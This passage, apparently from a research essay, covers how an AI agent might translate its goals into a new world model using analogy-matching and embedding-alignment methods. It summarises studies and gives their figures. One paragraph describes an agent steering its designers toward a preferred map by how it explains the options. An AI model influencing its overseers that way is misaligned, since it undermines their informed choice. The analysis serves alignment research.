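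The agent could avoid this result by giving the maps unequal weights, but it cannot get those weights from the structural scores. Forbus and Gentner used the scores only to rank mappings, so dividing Map A's score of 0.91 by the sum of the two scores gives 0.77, but not a probability. Description lengths do convert into probabilities, but in the two-tank example a small change in the code reversed which map was more probable.

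Asking the designers is often better than averaging. In the two-tank example, the agent only has to ask whether they want p or q to be hot, and they can answer using reasons that its utility function leaves out. The agent does not need to ask when its best action is the same under both maps, because the answer would not change what it does.

People can answer such a question only if they understand the new model well enough to know what they want from it. Most discussions of ontological crises use examples where the right answer seems fairly obvious, but *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes one that its author would not know how to resolve. An example on LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and has to rebuild their preferences around a different worldview. Such a person could not simply report what their old goals meant in the new terms. An agent also has to identify the people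 it should ask, which requires another translation if its new model describes them differently.

Systematicity could still help when a person makes the decision, because SME can narrow a very large number of possible maps to a few plausible ones. But people tend to rate comparisons with more shared structure as sounder, so an agent that explained Map A by its connected causes might persuade the person to choose it even if they had wanted the larger reserve. The person would be more likely to choose based on their reasons for the goal if the agent asked whether they want p or q to be hot and told them which is larger.

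## Finding relational structure in learned models

To compare structural scores, an agent needs both of its world models written as statements such as FLOW(u,v), because SME matches only such statements. A neural network learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers, which contains no readable statements. When it processes a sentence or an image, it produces an embedding, a long list of numbers that locates the item in an abstract space, usually near similar items. Researchers have aligned these spaces directly, using only the distances within each one. They have also used language models to write descriptions that a matching program can align.

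### Matching by similarity alone

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) describes ABSURDIST, a program that matches one person's concepts to another's. Its basic input is two tables, one for each person, that record how dissimilar each of that person's concepts is to the others. The tables contain no names and do not distinguish kinds of relation, such as "causes" or "part of". Goldstone and Rogosky left these out to test whether a single generic similarity would be enough.

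For each concept q in one system and x in the other, the program keeps a number C(q,x) between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it supports the match. The support comes from

R(q,x) = Σ exp(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|) × C(r,y) / (min(m,n) − 1),

summed over every other concept r in the first system and y in the second. D is the distance within a system, and m and n are the numbers of concepts. Joan's "mushroom" gains support as a match for John's "mushroom" if each is about equally far from its owner's "spores" and the two "spores" already match. Rival matches for the same concept reduce C. In effect, the program looks for matches that make the total of

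C(q,x) × C(r,y) × exp(−|D(q,r) − D(x,y)|)

large, with a penalty for giving a concept several partners.

Goldstone and Rogosky tested the program on random points in a plane and a copy in which they had moved each point slightly. At a noise level of 0.3 per cent, it found every correct match in fewer than half of the runs with three points, in 74 per cent of those with five and in 92 per cent of those with fifteen. More points allow more mistakes, but they also give each point a more distinctive set of distances to the others.

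A hint about one match improved the others too. With fifteen points and more noise, the program got 31 per cent of matches right without a hint. A hint raised accuracy well above 35.6 per cent, the most it could have reached if the hint had fixed only the match it concerned. An agent with many doubtful matches might therefore gain a lot by asking its designers about a single object.

In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) mapped real concepts between systems of embeddings derived from text, labelled images and audio. They scored each mapping by the Spearman correlation between the two systems' similarities, which is 1 when both systems rank all pairs of concepts by similarity in the same order. They sampled up to 10,000 mappings at each level of accuracy to check whether more accurate mappings scored higher. The correlation between score and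 accuracy was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30 and 0.98 with 300.

Even so, some wrong mappings scored higher than the correct one. Roads and Love call these misleading mappings. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by an average of 0.16 per cent, compared with 1.31 per cent for a swap between groups. Confusing a pear with an apple is a small mistake when naming pictures, but it matters more when translating a goal. If an agent should pick the apples and leave the pears, a mapping that swaps the two would make it do the opposite, yet would score almost as well as the correct mapping.

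Gromov-Wasserstein matching minimises the disagreement between distances:

Σ |d₁(i,k) − d₂(j,l)|² × η(i,j) × η(k,l).

Here η(i,j) is the share of the total weight that matches item i in the first system to item j in the second, and the sum covers all pairs of matches. *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025) applied this measure to sets of ten concepts in vision and language models. For the vast majority of models, the best matching was well above chance.

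### Translating between trained networks

Later methods translate whole embedding spaces. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained vec2vec to translate in both directions between two models' embeddings, using one model's embeddings of a million texts and the other's embeddings of a million different texts. A translated embedding should be indistinguishable from a genuine one, a translation there and back should return to its starting point, and the similarities between translated embeddings should agree with those in the new space. When they dropped either the round-trip or the similarity requirement, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero.

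The round trip resembles de Blanc's use of two maps, and it cannot detect a symmetry either. If one translator swaps two tanks and the other swaps them back, every round trip still ends where it began.

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) combines Gromov-Wasserstein matching with a comparison of how each item's distances to all the others are distributed. The table shows the share of test items for which each method, given no correct pairs, ranked the correct counterpart first.

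| Work | Models aligned | Candidates | Correct counterpart first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Text models, on text like their training data | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Jha and colleagues | Text models, on medical records | 8,192 | 1–100% |
| Jha and colleagues | A text model and CLIP, which learned from images and captions | 8,192 | 0–72% |
| Syrota and colleagues | Image models, on handwritten digits | 10,000 | 96–99% |
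| Syrota and colleagues | Image models, on faces | 19,962 | 80–82% |
| Syrota and colleagues | Models of lung cells that had learned from different cells | 10,000 | up to 38% |

The ranges for vec2vec cover different pairs of models. Text models with the same underlying architecture were often easy to align, even with simpler methods. When the architectures differed, ordinary Gromov-Wasserstein matching got almost no matches right, even though Jha and colleagues gave it the full set of correct targets to choose from.

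Alignment between images and text is coarser. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched clusters of images to clusters of texts by their internal similarities, then refined the result into a single rotation from one space to the other. On average, 15.4 per cent of the texts ranked above an image's true caption. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, achieves 0.06 per cent.

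In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran this method on 21 pairs of models with five random starts each. It failed in 68 of the 105 runs, where failure means that more than 5 per cent of texts rank above the true caption on average. They then pooled seven vision configurations into one space and three text models into another before aligning the two, and had no failures. They could pool the models because all the vision models had processed the same images and all the text models the same texts.

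Yin and colleagues also warn that the matching score can be high even when the matches are wrong. They suggest checking a map against the matches that other pairs of models produce. An agent could do something similar by training several versions of its new world model and comparing the resulting translations of its goal. Agreement between the translations would be some reassurance, but the comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the versions shared.

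Faces provide an example of such a mistake. Syrota and colleagues prove that distances and frequencies determine the alignment if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the items leaves all the distances and frequencies unchanged. Exact symmetries are rare, because a tiny change in how often different items occur can remove them. But flipping photographs of faces left to right leaves their distribution nearly unchanged. The method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs on faces, and in the failed runs it matched most faces to their mirror images. A goal about the left side of a face would then become a goal about the right side, and the error would be almost impossible to detect from the distances and frequencies.

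### The choice of distance

The same study partly addresses the problem of wording. Two networks can arrange the same images differently, so the straight-line distances between their embeddings can differ. Syrota and colleagues instead measure how much the decoded image changes along the path from one embedding to another. Stretching or bending a network's internal space changes the straight-line distances but not this measure. Across image models trained under different assumptions, the image-based distances correlated above 0.97, while straight-line distances correlated at 0.71 for digits and 0.61 for clothing.

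An agent that changes its world model could measure the distance between two states by how much the sensor readings they lead to differ, since both models predict those readings. But this brings the agent back to prediction matching. In the two-tank example, the old states (9, 3) and (3, 9) lead to identical readings, so the distance between them is zero and does not settle the choice between Map A and Map B. The theorem does not apply there, because it assumes that different states correspond to different observations.

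Researchers also disagree about how much structure independently trained networks share. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity measures for network size and found that models place the same items close together, but found little evidence that they share an overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement in relational structure at both scales, but much less when the distances themselves had to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) traces the loss of large-scale agreement to a step in the correction for network size and describes the question as open. The answer matters for Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which compares all distances, including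 those between very different items.

### What pairwise similarities leave out

In the two-tank example, each model has two objects and therefore one distance, which is the same from u to v as from v to u. So any score that compares only these distances gives Map A and Map B the same total, whatever the models contain about flow and its causes.

Adding objects does not always help. Suppose a heater warms some water and the water warms a room. The water is at a distance of 1 from both the heater and the room, which are at a distance of 2 from each other. In a second model, x warms y and y warms z, with the same distances. Pairing the heater, water and room with x, y and z preserves every distance, but so does pairing them with z, y and x. The second pairing matches the source of the heat in one model with its destination in the other. SME would reject it because WARMS(heater, water) would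 correspond to WARMS(z, y), which is false.

A separate table for each relation, with different entries for the two directions, would handle the heater example. But CAUSE[GREATER(u,v), FLOW(u,v)] links two statements, each about a pair of objects, and a table of such links is much larger. With n = 100 objects, a table for one relation has n², or 10,000, entries, while a table of links between statements has n⁴, or 100 million. SME avoids such tables by recording only the statements that are true.

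Frequencies can break a tie that distances cannot, but for a different reason than systematicity does. Suppose u is usually fuller than v in the old model, and p is usually hotter than q in the new one. Only Map A then translates common new states into common old ones. This choice depends only on GREATER and would be the same if neither model contained any causes.

Distances may still reflect causal structure indirectly. Two things with similar causal roles may appear in similar sentences, and a network that learned from those sentences would place them close together. In a large system, enough similarities of this kind could identify the right match. But the alignment score does not distinguish them from similarities of colour or topic, so a high score is not evidence that the matched relations form a connected system. Similarity matching could help an agent find plausible matches for thousands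 of objects, but measuring systematicity would still require statements of relations.

### Whether language models align relations

A language model can compare two descriptions without a separate matching program. If it preferred connected relations as people do, its judgement might replace the structural score. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve several kinds of analogy problem without special training, often as well as people. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell then changed the problems by rearranging the alphabet in letter-string problems or replacing it with symbols, and by moving the blank in grids of digits. People could generally still solve them, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. The same survey describes a later experiment by Musker and colleagues in which Claude 3 matched people on analogies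 that depended on meaning, while GPT-4 and a large Llama model did not.

More recent models do much better at recognising analogies between stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, used stories that illustrate proverbs. In one, an entrepreneur reflects that early hardships were worth it. In a matching story, a presenter in a small village becomes stronger by overcoming obstacles. Each model rated 20 candidate stories, some of which shared the original's proverb. Both the matches and the distractors included stories that resembled the original on the surface and stories that did not, so a model could not rank them well by surface similarity alone.

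| Model | Mean average precision | Matching story ranked above a non-matching one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 89% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.35 | 49% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.35 | 45% |

Mean average precision is 1 when every matching story ranks above every other story. The small Llama models did no better than guessing, which would rank a matching story above a non-matching one half the time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from late 2025, so newer models may do better.

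McGovern and colleagues also tested the Llama models with probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity. The best probe for matching stories reached 0.35, about the same as asking the model, and no layer was clearly better than the others. On another task, finding parallel phrases in Latin sermons, the probes reached 0.93, while the models' answers scored 0.17 to 0.18. This suggests that a network can contain information that its answers do not use, though the probes may have detected position rather than rhetoric, because parallel phrases tend to be close together and a classifier given only the distance between them reached 0.98. The study did not probe GPT-5.2 or Claude, and its results do not explain how those models recognise an analogy.

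None of these tests isolates systematicity, because stories that illustrate the same proverb share a theme and an outcome as well as connected relations. A test like Clement and Gentner's would isolate it by offering two equally good matches, only one of which is connected to a shared cause. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews the evidence and finds no strong experimental support for the claim that language models prefer connected systems of relations. It mentions isolated results in which a model seemed sensitive to deeper structure, but treats the question as unsettled. An agent that asked a language model which translation map was the better analogy could therefore get a sensible answer without knowing whether that answer reflected shared causes, a shared theme or familiar wording.

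### Language models that write the descriptions

Hybrid systems use a language model to turn text into a structured description and another program to do the matching, which people can then inspect. One example is FAME, a descendant of SME. It uses a language model to extract the relations between entities and then searches for a good mapping (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*).

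Khojasteh and colleagues built YARN, which finds analogies between whole stories using its own matching component instead of SME. A language model first divides each story into events, such as "Johnny had too many projects". It then describes each event more abstractly, in this case as "tasks workload", a "struggle" and the "main event". To compare two stories, the matching component scores every pair of events, one from each story, and combines the pairs into a one-to-one mapping. Johnny's workload can match the end of a relationship in another story, because both are described as a struggle and as the main event.

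The abstract descriptions consistently improved the results, which matched or exceeded those of language models working alone. The remaining errors included descriptions at the wrong level of abstraction and missed causes that the story only implied. Missing causes would be a serious weakness in a system meant to measure systematicity, because a causal relation adds to the structural score only when it is written as a CAUSE statement.

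Some of YARN's labels also couldn't be used to translate a goal. "Struggle" and "gain" record whether an event is good or bad for the characters. An agent that matched new states to old ones by such labels would already have to know which new states were good, which is what the translation is supposed to determine.

Other researchers have combined neural networks with SME itself. Gentner and Forbus cite work in which a language model helped a symbolic language system learn by reading, and a version of SME that used embeddings in its structural evaluation. A computer-vision network has also supplied input for CogSketch. Gentner and Forbus consider it an open question whether generative AI can perform analogy without a symbolic system.

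A language model could describe both of an agent's world models in one vocabulary, but it would then have the influence that Chalmers and colleagues attributed to the people who write SME's inputs. If it were given both world models together, it might add connections that favored one map. Designers could reduce this risk by having it describe each world model separately, many times, and checking whether the same map always ranked first.

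That check would not show whether the descriptions were accurate. Like the human simulator in the diamond example, a language model trained on human writing might describe an installation as a person would, whatever the agent's network represented. Probes read the network more directly, but someone has to choose in advance which relations to probe for, and the network may not use everything a probe can detect.

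### Transferring a goal

The studies of learned embeddings used their alignments to transfer several kinds of information. Jha and colleagues recovered the topics of tweets, diseases in patient records and some of the content of corporate emails. Schnaus and colleagues and Yin and colleagues transferred the names of image categories, and Syrota and colleagues identified types of lung cell. None of these studies transferred a reward or a goal. Liu and Stone's football program transferred estimates of reward, but it did not align the internal representations of trained networks.

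Moving a goal would be technically simple once an alignment f existed, because the agent could use U(f(x)) as before. But errors would matter differently than they do in biology, where a method that finds the right type for nine cells in ten is useful because a biologist can ignore the occasional mistake. An agent that acts on its translated goal looks for the states with the highest value, and these may be exactly the ones that f has mistranslated as valuable.

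Researchers could test this by training two networks on the same simulated installation, stating a goal in one and translating it into the other. Because they built the simulation, they would know which translation was right. If the simulation had a symmetry like that of the two tanks, they could also measure how often the map with the higher structural score was correct.
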